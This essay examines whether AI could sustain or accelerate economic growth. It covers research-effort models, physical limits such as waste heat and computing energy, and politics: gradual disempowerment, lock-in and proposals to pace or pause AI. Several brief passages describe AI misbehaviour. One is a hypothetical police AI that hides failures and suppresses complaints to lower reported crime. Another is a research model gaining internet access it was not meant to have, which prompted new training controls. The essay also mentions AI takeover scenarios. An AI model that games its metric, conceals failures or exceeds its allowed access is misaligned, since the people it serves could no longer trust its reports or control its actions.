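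Suppose income per person starts out growing at 1 percent a year and population shrinks by 1 percent a year. With a typical estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, income after *t* years is

(1 + 3 × (1 − e^(−0.01*t*)))^(1/3)

times its starting level. It can never rise more than about 59 percent above that level. The table compares this baseline with two cases in which AI adds to research effort in the same model.

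| Research effort | Income after 10 years | After 50 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 1 percent a year (no AI) | 1.09 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Stays constant because AI replaces the missing researchers | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Rises 3 percent a year because AI does more and more research | 1.11 | 1.65 | 7.4 |

Replacing the missing researchers isn't enough to keep growth at 1 percent, because ideas still get harder to find. With replacement alone, income is 25 percent above the baseline after two centuries. If AI raises total research effort by 3 percent a year, growth stays at 1 percent, and income goes from less than 2 percent above the baseline after ten years to nearly five times the baseline after 200. The long-run effect is therefore very large even though growth never accelerates.

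Research effort would have to grow about 400-fold over the two centuries. At the recent pace of chip production, with capacity doubling every ten months, a 400-fold increase would take only about seven years. AI would also have to be capable of doing the research, which is a harder condition to meet.

This argument depends on fewer assumptions than the intelligence explosion, but its baseline is uncertain too. World population is still growing, so the gap would take longer to open than the table shows. Jones also notes that groups with high birth rates could become a larger share of the population, which might stop the decline. If growth would have continued at 1 percent a year without AI, an AI that only keeps it at that rate has no long-run effect on income.

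Even with a stable population, baseline growth may not be exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If productivity rises each year by 1 percent of today's level, it triples in 200 years, whereas with 1 percent compound growth it rises more than sevenfold. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), found that the yearly amount had increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so this version of history also has jumps.

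### What a handful of cases can support

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they read history differently. For example, Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis can each fit a different curve to the past. Kurzweil, an inventor, thinks each technology follows an S-curve, but a new technology takes over as the old one's curve flattens, so overall progress stays exponential. Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, suspects that overall progress also follows an S-curve and that we are near its middle.

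Fitting curves to past growth is a poor way to predict where it will level off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, although he didn't present this as a firm forecast. About 92 percent of Americans now use the internet. Adoption was an easy case because it can't exceed 100 percent of the population, while nobody knows the maximum for technology.

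DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, argues that the great break already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and that we may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. He holds this view even though his own estimates can look like a curve heading for infinity.

DeLong's own series has nine cases in which one can compare a doubling with the one before, counting the doubling still under way after 1995, which had already taken more than 20 years when the list was made. The later doubling was shorter in six of the nine, but not in either of the last two. Weighting all nine equally gives a probability of about two thirds that the next doubling will be shorter, and trusting only the modern data gives a much lower one. Either way, there are too few cases to justify near-certainty that growth will stay at its recent rate, or to support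 a date like 2047.

Fisher and Severini go further and say that such questions cannot be answered by scientific proof. That is too pessimistic about the question that matters most for AI. If growth stopped accelerating because richer societies stopped producing more researchers, then whether it accelerates again depends largely on whether AI can do researchers' work. Measurements of how well AI does research can test that, and they will be much better evidence than another estimate of world output in the year 0.

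## How much growth the laws of physics allow

Roodman's curve reaches infinity in 2047, but the energy available to an economy is finite. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 2 × 10¹³ times as much. Energy use has historically grown by close to 2.3 percent a year, a rate that multiplies it by ten every century. If it grows at 2.3 percent a year from now on, it will match the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years. At 30 percent a year, it will reach the same limit in about 117 years.

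In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy extends the calculation and finds that another 1,100 years of 2.3 percent growth would require the energy of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, even though light takes 100,000 years to cross it. He offers this as an example of how absurd it is to extend growth rates blindly, not as a forecast. On Earth, the same growth becomes impossible much earlier.

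### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or a fusion reactor. Earth can shed that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. Murphy calculates the temperature at which outgoing heat balances incoming heat:

*T* = ((*S* + *p*) / 4*b*)^(1/4) + 33

*S* is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of the disc it presents to the Sun. *p* is the heat from human energy use, spread over the same disc, and is now about 0.16 watts per square metre. *b* is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The 33 degrees are a rough allowance for the greenhouse effect. With today's energy use, *T* is 288 kelvin, or 15 °C.

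| Energy use relative to today | Warming from waste heat | Years at 2.3 percent growth | Years at 30 percent | Years if it doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 °C | 100 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 °C | 200 | 18 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 °C | 300 | 26 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 70 °C | 400 | 35 | 13 |
| 2 × 10¹³ (the Sun's entire output) | – | 1,350 | 117 | 44 |

At 2.3 percent growth, the oceans would reach boiling point a little after year 400.

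Solar power mostly avoids this problem, because panels absorb sunlight that would largely have warmed the planet anyway. But the sunlight reaching Earth is limited. Murphy's earlier essay, Resilience's *Galactic-scale energy* (2011), estimates that covering all of Earth's land with panels of 20 percent efficiency could support 275 years of 2.3 percent annual growth. Perfectly efficient panels would add 70 years, and covering the oceans would add another 55. So growth at this rate would reach its limit on Earth after about 400 years with either solar power or fusion.

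Murphy thinks energy use may well peak within decades as fossil fuels run down, and he doesn't expect waste heat ever to become a real concern. Full automation could change that. If output doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible, and energy use kept pace, waste heat would warm the planet by 1 °C in about seven years and by 10 °C in ten. Within a decade, an industrial explosion would have to slow down, use far less energy per unit of output, or move into space.

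The slow version of the claim faces no such problem for a long time. The energy used per unit of world output falls by about 1 percent a year. If that continued, an economy growing 2.5 percent a year would use about 19 times as much energy after 200 years as it does today, which would warm the Earth by about 0.2 °C.

### The energy cost of computing

How much AI a given energy supply can run depends on how efficient the chips are. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that one switch of a modern logic gate uses between a thousand and a million times that minimum.

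A useful operation takes many switches. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre with its Vera Rubin chips can perform 2 × 10²¹ low-precision (four-bit) operations a second. That is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, enough to erase 17 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

Conventional chips can close only a small part of this gap. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the limit from the energy used by a chip's parts. Storing a bit reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. Each four-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors, and possibly 3,000. Charging the wires between them probably uses more energy than the switching.

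The central estimate of the limit on chips' energy efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. That is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time of the estimate. Efficiency has doubled roughly every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

By a rough estimate, AI computing on Earth could grow about 11-million-fold with conventional chips. The starting point is a projection cited by Litowitz and colleagues that AI in the United States will use up to 326 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, an average of 37 gigawatts. The estimate assumes that AI's energy use rises from there to 100 times humanity's current total, the level that causes 1 °C of warming, and that chips become 200 times as efficient. If compute kept tripling every year, this growth would take only about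 15 years.

*Photons = Tokens* also gives a much larger estimate of the room for improvement. Generating one token takes about 1.8 joules, roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum energy needed to erase the roughly 12 bits that the paper assigns to a token. But each token takes about a trillion arithmetic operations, and nearly all of them would have to be done without erasing any information to get close to that minimum.

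### Computing without erasing

A computer could in principle avoid Landauer's minimum, because it applies to erasing information and not to computing as such. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns a 1 only if both are 1. If it returns a 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, so the gate has lost information and must release heat. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes Charles Bennett's 1973 proof that reversible operations are enough for any computation.

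In practice, the savings are still small. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing that recovers part of its energy by running its logic backwards. It used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. To save energy, such chips have to change their voltages gradually, which makes them slow. Even an ideal machine would use some energy, because it has to erase its errors. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that reaching Landauer's minimum would take infinitely long.

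Lloyd also calculates that one kilogram of matter, with all its mass turned into energy, could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics, because the energy available for an operation limits how fast it can happen. The memory of such a computer would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even at an error rate of one in ten billion, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

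Heat limits computing long before speed does. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored a bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off heat with more than 100 times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth.

Lloyd's limits are weak evidence of what anyone will be able to build. The human brain is better evidence because it exists. It runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). If AI systems could match the brain in both ability and efficiency, the energy humanity uses today could run a trillion of them.

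*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that more computing inevitably means more heat. That isn't necessarily true while efficiency is improving, but efficiency gains don't guarantee less heat. Litowitz and colleagues point out that cheaper computing can increase demand so much that total energy use rises, as coal use did when steam engines became more efficient.

### Growth beyond Earth

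Capturing the Sun's entire output would take an enormous number of solar collectors in space. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) consider how a civilisation could build them by taking apart the planet Mercury. They assume that machines can do any task people can, including building more machines, and treat this as plausible within the next few millennia.

1. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
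2. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space.
3. Factories turn half of that material into collectors that orbit the Sun and beam energy back to Mercury.
4. The extra energy speeds up the mining.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into launching material and that new solar collectors take five years to build and place in orbit. Even so, in their model Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. They note that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works.

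Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to send probes to 760 million galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could copy itself using material it finds. If the machine instead weighed 500 tonnes, like one proposed in 1980, the launches would take 11,400 years of solar output. Nobody can build either version today, so the calculation shows only that known physics doesn't forbid such a project.

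Leaving the Solar System makes more matter and energy available but doesn't allow exponential growth to continue. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a constant speed occupies a sphere whose radius is proportional to time, *t*. The sphere's volume, and on average the matter and energy inside it, grow in proportion to *t*³. The growth rate of *t*³ is 3/*t*, which is 3 percent a year after 100 years, 0.3 percent after 1,000 and 0.03 percent after 10,000. Faster ships would reach more matter, but the growth rate would fall in the same way. If settlers used up everything as soon as they arrived, only the frontier would be active, and the economy would grow in proportion to the sphere's surface area, or *t*².

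Even this slower growth has to end, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies at 99 percent of the speed of light, and 116 million at half the speed of light. If distance were no obstacle, energy use growing at 2.3 percent a year would go from the output of one galaxy to that of 4 billion in less than 1,000 years.

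### Can value grow without more matter?

Physical limits on growth apply to energy and matter, whereas economic output measures what people are willing to pay for. A better novel, for example, doesn't need more paper than a worse one. If value can keep growing while resource use stays fixed, economic growth might continue after physical growth has stopped.

In his Overcoming Bias post *Limits To Growth*, Hanson supposes that the world economy keeps doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years, which multiplies it by 10²⁰⁰. There are only about 10⁷⁰ atoms within a million light years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person 10¹⁴⁰ times as rich.

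The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter", and that everyone could rule a utopia in virtual reality. Hanson replied by asking what people would give up for such a life. Someone who is barely surviving, and whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income, might choose between today's average income, about 20 times as much, and a gamble on becoming 10¹⁴⁰ times as rich. The gamble would be the better choice even if winning required 69 ten-sided dice to all come up 1. Hanson doubts that humans could enjoy anything enough to justify those odds.

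Hanson's example depends heavily on the assumption that satisfaction rises with the square root of income. If it rises with the logarithm of income, another common assumption, the same person should take the gamble only if the chance of winning is at least about 1 percent. That is a reasonable choice, and becoming 10¹⁴⁰ times as rich would then raise satisfaction only about 100 times as much as reaching today's average income would. His argument therefore better supports the claim that well-being can't grow exponentially forever than the claim that measured income can't.

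Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, makes a similar calculation with 2 percent growth. After 8,200 years, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its current size, more than one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky tries to picture something that valuable by imagining that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who spends a whole year feeling that good. An economy growing 2 percent a year would reach this value after about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better.

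Karnofsky acknowledges that this isn't a proof, but asks why a growth rate only a couple of centuries old should last for 10,000 years. That seems a fair question to put to anyone who expects growth to continue indefinitely. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he answers readers who don't care about limits so far away by noting that 10,000 years is short compared with the age of the universe. Those readers have a point if the comparison is between 2026 and 2226, because the limit matters on that scale only if growth becomes much faster. He estimates that an economy doubling every year would reach the limit within about 250 years, and one doubling every month within 20.

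### A floor under the price of energy

Murphy argues that economic growth would stop well within a century of the end of physical growth. Efficiency gains could sustain growth for a while, but electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum, though computing has far more room to improve. Once these gains run out, all growth would have to come from goods and services that need no additional resources.

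Suppose half of today's economy depends on physical resources. If their supply is fixed and the economy grows tenfold every century, their share of it falls to 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would become almost free relative to people's incomes, though nobody could live without them. Murphy thinks this can't happen, because one person could then afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price.

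This part of his argument is weak. Competition and law can prevent such a monopoly, and people in rich countries already spend a much smaller share of their income on food than their ancestors did. A better argument for the same conclusion is that a fixed supply of energy could become a weak link that slows growth. If people can switch to things that need little energy, growth can continue for longer.

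How large the economy can grow depends on how far energy's share of output can fall. In Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy reconstructs a dinner conversation in which an economist suggests this share could fall from roughly 10 percent now to a minimum of 1 percent. If the supply and real price of energy stayed the same, the economy could grow tenfold before reaching that minimum. With a minimum of 0.01 percent, it could grow a thousandfold. Nobody knows the true minimum, so the argument supports the idea that growth has a ceiling but doesn't show that the ceiling is close.

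Murphy later conceded to the economist that quality of life could keep improving on a fixed supply of energy, perhaps for thousands of years, though he doubts it could improve by 2 percent a year.

### How a ceiling can close the gap

The laws of physics allow AI to have enormous effects over the next few centuries, but a limit on growth changes how a world with AI compares with one without it. Suppose energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year without AI and by 30 percent with it, and that both have to stop at the Sun's total output. The world with AI would reach that limit much sooner, but the world without AI would eventually reach it too.

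| Year | Energy use with AI, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 160,000 |
| 117 | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| 200 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,350 | 1 |

The gap is widest after 117 years, when the world with AI reaches the ceiling. It then shrinks for more than 1,200 years until the baseline catches up. In this example, AI's effect is far larger after two centuries than after ten years, but eventually disappears. Even faster growth with AI would make the gap peak sooner, but the two worlds would still be equal by year 1,350.

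The gap closes only if the world without AI would eventually reach the same ceiling, which is a strong assumption. If a shrinking population ended growth, as in Jones's model, that world would stay far below any physical limit. A catastrophe could also stop growth long before it reached the ceiling. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) consider it unlikely that civilisation will stay roughly as it is into the distant future, and count catastrophe, radical technological change and expansion into space among the alternatives. If people could never capture most of the Sun's energy without AI, the gap in the table would stay near its peak for as long as the world with AI could maintain its level.

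## How institutions and politics could sustain or stop the process

People could decide to stop improving AI long before it reached any physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could greatly slow AI's deployment even if AI sped up its own research enough for progress to keep accelerating. But stopping would mean giving up large advantages, and AI may weaken people's ability to make such decisions.

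### Competition and dependence

Companies will be under pressure to let AI make decisions because their competitors will do so. Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million, and having people check AI's decisions adds 5 percent to its costs. Its profit falls from $10 million to $5.5 million, so a competitor that skips the checks has almost twice as much to invest. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure to reach even decisions about investment and suppliers. They also describe a pressure that begins before AI can do a job. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, and employers who can't find translators will have more reason to use AI.

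States compete too. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) argues that competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice has. Farming societies gradually displaced hunter-gatherers because they could feed more people, and countries that didn't industrialise fell behind those that did, whatever their people valued.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame an economy whose goal is endless growth. They propose capping resource use and favoring AI tools over agents that act on their own. A cap on energy or materials would directly weaken the economic feedback loop. But it wouldn't end military competition, and a country that adopted it alone would probably fall behind.

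AI systems can be hard to remove once installed. In an example from Clarke and Whittlestone, the police hand over more and more work to AI trained to minimise reported crime. Reported crime falls, at first because the AI is good at the job and later because it hides failures and suppresses complaints. Meanwhile, the police train fewer people, so taking the work back becomes impractical. This kind of dependence keeps AI in use but doesn't ensure that it improves, because a society that can't manage without its existing AI could still ban the training of better systems.

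### Losing influence gradually

Whether a society could pass such a ban depends on who influences its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60 percent of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending, which wages largely fund, makes up about 70 percent. If AI does most of the work, several changes could reinforce each other:

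1. Income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, and perhaps eventually to AI systems themselves.
2. AI companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
3. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. New rules make it easier to replace people, which shifts more income.

This could happen without a sudden jump in capability or any AI system trying to take power, and even while people get richer. If the economy grows 10 percent a year and people's income grows 3 percent, they are more than four times as rich after 50 years, but their share of total income has fallen by 96 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

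The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes the problem worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that people will interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. They may do so early, because people act on what they expect. A rumour can bankrupt a sound bank if it leads enough customers to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before such AI exists.

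Some opposition has already come from inside the industry. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of leading AI companies, according to a copy of the list of signatures (akrolsmir, 2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI.

Jedlička is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out opposition. But AI could weaken people's means of opposing it. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and it loses its force once AI can replace them. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, while the economy still depends on human work. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

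### Effects that last without growth

If people lost influence permanently, AI's effect would last even if AI never improved again. Clarke and Whittlestone looked for effects that would still matter to people about 100 years from now. They left out cases where AI merely speeds things up, because they find the arguments that speed matters in the long run less certain. If Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, somebody else probably would have soon afterwards, so his work may have made no difference a century later. They found five areas where AI's effects could last:

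- **Science.** AI could make discoveries that people would otherwise never make, or help someone build a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions.
- **Cooperation and conflict.** AI could help countries make commitments they can trust. It could also find hidden nuclear launch sites and so tempt a country to strike first.
- **Power and inequality.** If people can no longer earn a living by working, those who already own AI and other capital could control the future.
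- **Knowledge and problem solving.** AI could help people reason, or it could flood them with persuasive falsehoods until they stop trusting any source.
- **Values.** AI could help people shape the future deliberately, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended.

How much AI's effects on society matter in the long run depends on whether they persist, and many changes don't. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill examines how AI could make its effects persist. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any intellectual task a person can, is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would cause explosive technological progress.

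Four of his seven mechanisms would give people more control over the future. A government could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution, and keep copies of the original to check whether later versions have drifted from it. Rulers could live indefinitely, perhaps as digital copies. They could design the values of the next generation, most of which might be AI. People could also modify their own minds so that their beliefs never change.

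The other three would remove things that have disrupted past regimes. Once a society had invented nearly everything it could, no new technology would upset the balance of power. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, even several powers could keep what they had. Lock-in could therefore be strongest after growth had ended.

A regime could build up to permanent control in stages. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, a regime that keeps doubling the period this way has a 59 percent chance of lasting 310 years, because it needs only five successes. A regime that has to renew its power every ten years needs 31 successes and has a 4 percent chance. To last indefinitely, the regime that doubles the period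 would also have to make each step safer than the one before.

Past attempts to make a society's values permanent failed, but AI might remove the limits that rulers faced. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. MacAskill argues that such reversals don't rule out permanence later, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. He says past rulers were limited because they died, misjudged events and couldn't choose their successors' values.

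That reply shows why history could be a poor guide, but not that the new methods would work. Developers can't yet reliably give AI the goals they intend, and an AGI that enforced the wrong constitution would give its makers no control over the future. It may also be easier to destroy something permanently than to preserve a regime. The Catholic Church wiped out Catharism, a Christian sect, across Europe by 1350, but the Church has changed greatly since.

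Possible futures differ greatly in how good they would be, and MacAskill expects events this century to reduce that variance by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement that relies on an expectation of rapid AI progress. But someone who thought it ten times too high would still expect this century to have an unusually lasting effect.

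### Attempts to slow AI down

In 2026, AI companies began proposing limits on their own work. Anthropic asked for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI started improving itself faster than society could manage (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI capabilities had to advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

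In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei argues against stopping AI development completely, because doing so would be infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, and that limit both how fast AI improves AI and the overall pace of progress.

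Anthropic has adopted a version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

A compulsory wait between generations of AI models has little effect while each generation takes months to develop, but it matters a lot if AI speeds up its own development. A 90-day wait allows only about four generations a year, however fast AI does research. If each generation doubles capability, the most it can grow in a year is 16-fold. A 14-day wait would hardly restrain an intelligence explosion, because it allows 26 generations a year, or a 67-million-fold gain. Neither wait limits how much a single generation can improve on the last.

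In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist instead suggests limiting capability. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss, combined with other measures, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One milestone would be a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities once OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace of improvement since February, a company would cross that range in about seven weeks.

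It is hard to base a rule on loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models make the same total error on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the second model's loss per token is a third lower. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character.

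Cheating on a limit on pretraining loss is harder to prevent. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and it would stay within the limit because it would score badly on ordinary text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and conclude that a loss limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing AI. The limit also wouldn't cover advances made after pretraining.

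These promises are easier to make than to enforce. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and inducing others to race, even as it encourages them to be more careful. Government action would address part of this problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down now, starting with a temporary pause. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments.

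Courts could force a halt or make one harder to arrange. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued leading developers to block further work on the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. Chatbot subscribers had sued several of the same companies two months earlier, according to the Associated Press, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors.

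Local opposition has also led developers to cancel some data centres in the United States. Cancellations would affect AI's long-run course only if they reduced total computing power, and a company that loses one site can often build elsewhere. If compute would otherwise triple every year, and opponents permanently blocked a quarter of all new capacity, it would grow 2.5-fold a year instead. It would then take six years to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in five.

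### Why nuclear power and human cloning stalled

Societies have held back technologies before. American utilities ordered many nuclear reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s, then cancelled more than 100 of them. Electricity demand grew more slowly than expected, interest rates were high and construction costs kept rising, partly because of stricter safety rules. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island increased public opposition, but new orders had already nearly stopped. Utilities could burn coal or gas instead, so they gave up little by stopping.

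France had little fossil fuel of its own and built most of its reactors within about two decades. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, for which it had no substitute.

Human cloning stalled for different reasons. In 1996, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the only lamb from 277 attempts. Scientists in China have since cloned monkeys, but many countries banned reproductive cloning of people, and nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. Most people found the idea repugnant, the failures would have been horrifying, and hardly anyone stood to gain. Countries could also ban cloning without becoming poorer or weaker than their neighbours.

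Like nuclear power, AI depends on expensive, conspicuous buildings, and a serious accident could lead to rules that make it much more expensive. It also needs a lot of electricity. But AI promises large profits and military advantages, so the main reasons nuclear power was easy to give up mostly don't apply. The comparison would be closer if AI turned out to be less useful than its developers expect, or if countries could verify that their rivals had also stopped developing it.

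Japan restrained a technology for much longer. Clarke and Whittlestone report that it largely eliminated firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, and that a social order dominated by samurai lasted more than 200 years. Some historians think many more guns remained than this account suggests. From 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced Japan to take up firearms again. A country can hold back a powerful technology for centuries, but only while it isn't threatened by a rival that has the technology. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would face no such outside rival, but it would have to prevent one from emerging.

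### Catastrophe

A catastrophe could stop AI's growth even if no one chose to stop it. The long-run courses that Baum and colleagues distinguish can overlap, since a technological breakthrough could lead to either catastrophe or expansion into space.

How long the damage lasts depends on recovery. If a war halves output and growth then resumes at 2 percent a year, the economy stays at half the size it would otherwise have been. If it instead grows at 3 percent, it catches up after about 70 years. Human extinction would leave a gap that keeps widening, from 1.2 times today's annual output after ten years to 52 times after 200. A catastrophe that ended growth would therefore have a larger effect in the long run than in the near term, even without any feedback loop in AI.

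Even a small annual risk becomes large over centuries. A 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to 5 percent over ten years and 63 percent over 200. Anyone who expects AI to keep improving society for centuries has to assume that such risks are very low or will fall. AI could help lower them, for example by detecting disease outbreaks early. But many experts think AI could also cause a catastrophe. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of computer scientists gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

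Growth could continue after a catastrophe for people, and output could reach record levels even if no people were left to benefit. MacAskill thinks that if AI disempowered or killed humanity, it would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. Baum and colleagues would still call this human civilisation, because their definition includes any civilisation that traces back to today's population, even one led by machines.

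### What a ten-year pause would change

The table shows how a ten-year pause changes the size of the economy relative to a world without AI, which grows 2 percent a year.

| Effect of AI | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds half a point to growth, no pause | 1.05 | 1.10 | 4.3 |
| The same, starting after a ten-year pause | 1.00 | 1.05 | 4.1 |
| Raises growth to 20 percent for ten years, no pause | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
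| The same, starting after a ten-year pause | 1.00 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

For the first ten years, the pause removes AI's entire effect. After 300 years, it makes a difference of about 5 percent in the slow case and none in the fast one. The pause mainly harms people who are alive while it lasts. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A ten-year ban could delay progress by less than ten years. If the ban covered only the training of new models, and a dollar bought 40 percent more computing each year, the same budget would buy 29 times as much computing when the ban ended. Developers could then make up some of the lost progress quickly. Leicht worries about development resuming from a worse position, which could also happen if less careful developers kept working in secret.

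A pause matters far more if it changes the probability of a catastrophe or a bad lock-in. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI soon destroys everything of value, and otherwise it brings the same benefit every year for 300 years. A ten-year pause gives up one thirtieth of that benefit, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about three percentage points. A pause that let a more reckless group take the lead could raise the risk.

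What developers do during a pause can matter more than how long it lasts. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Eleven days is negligible over the next 300 years, but according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.
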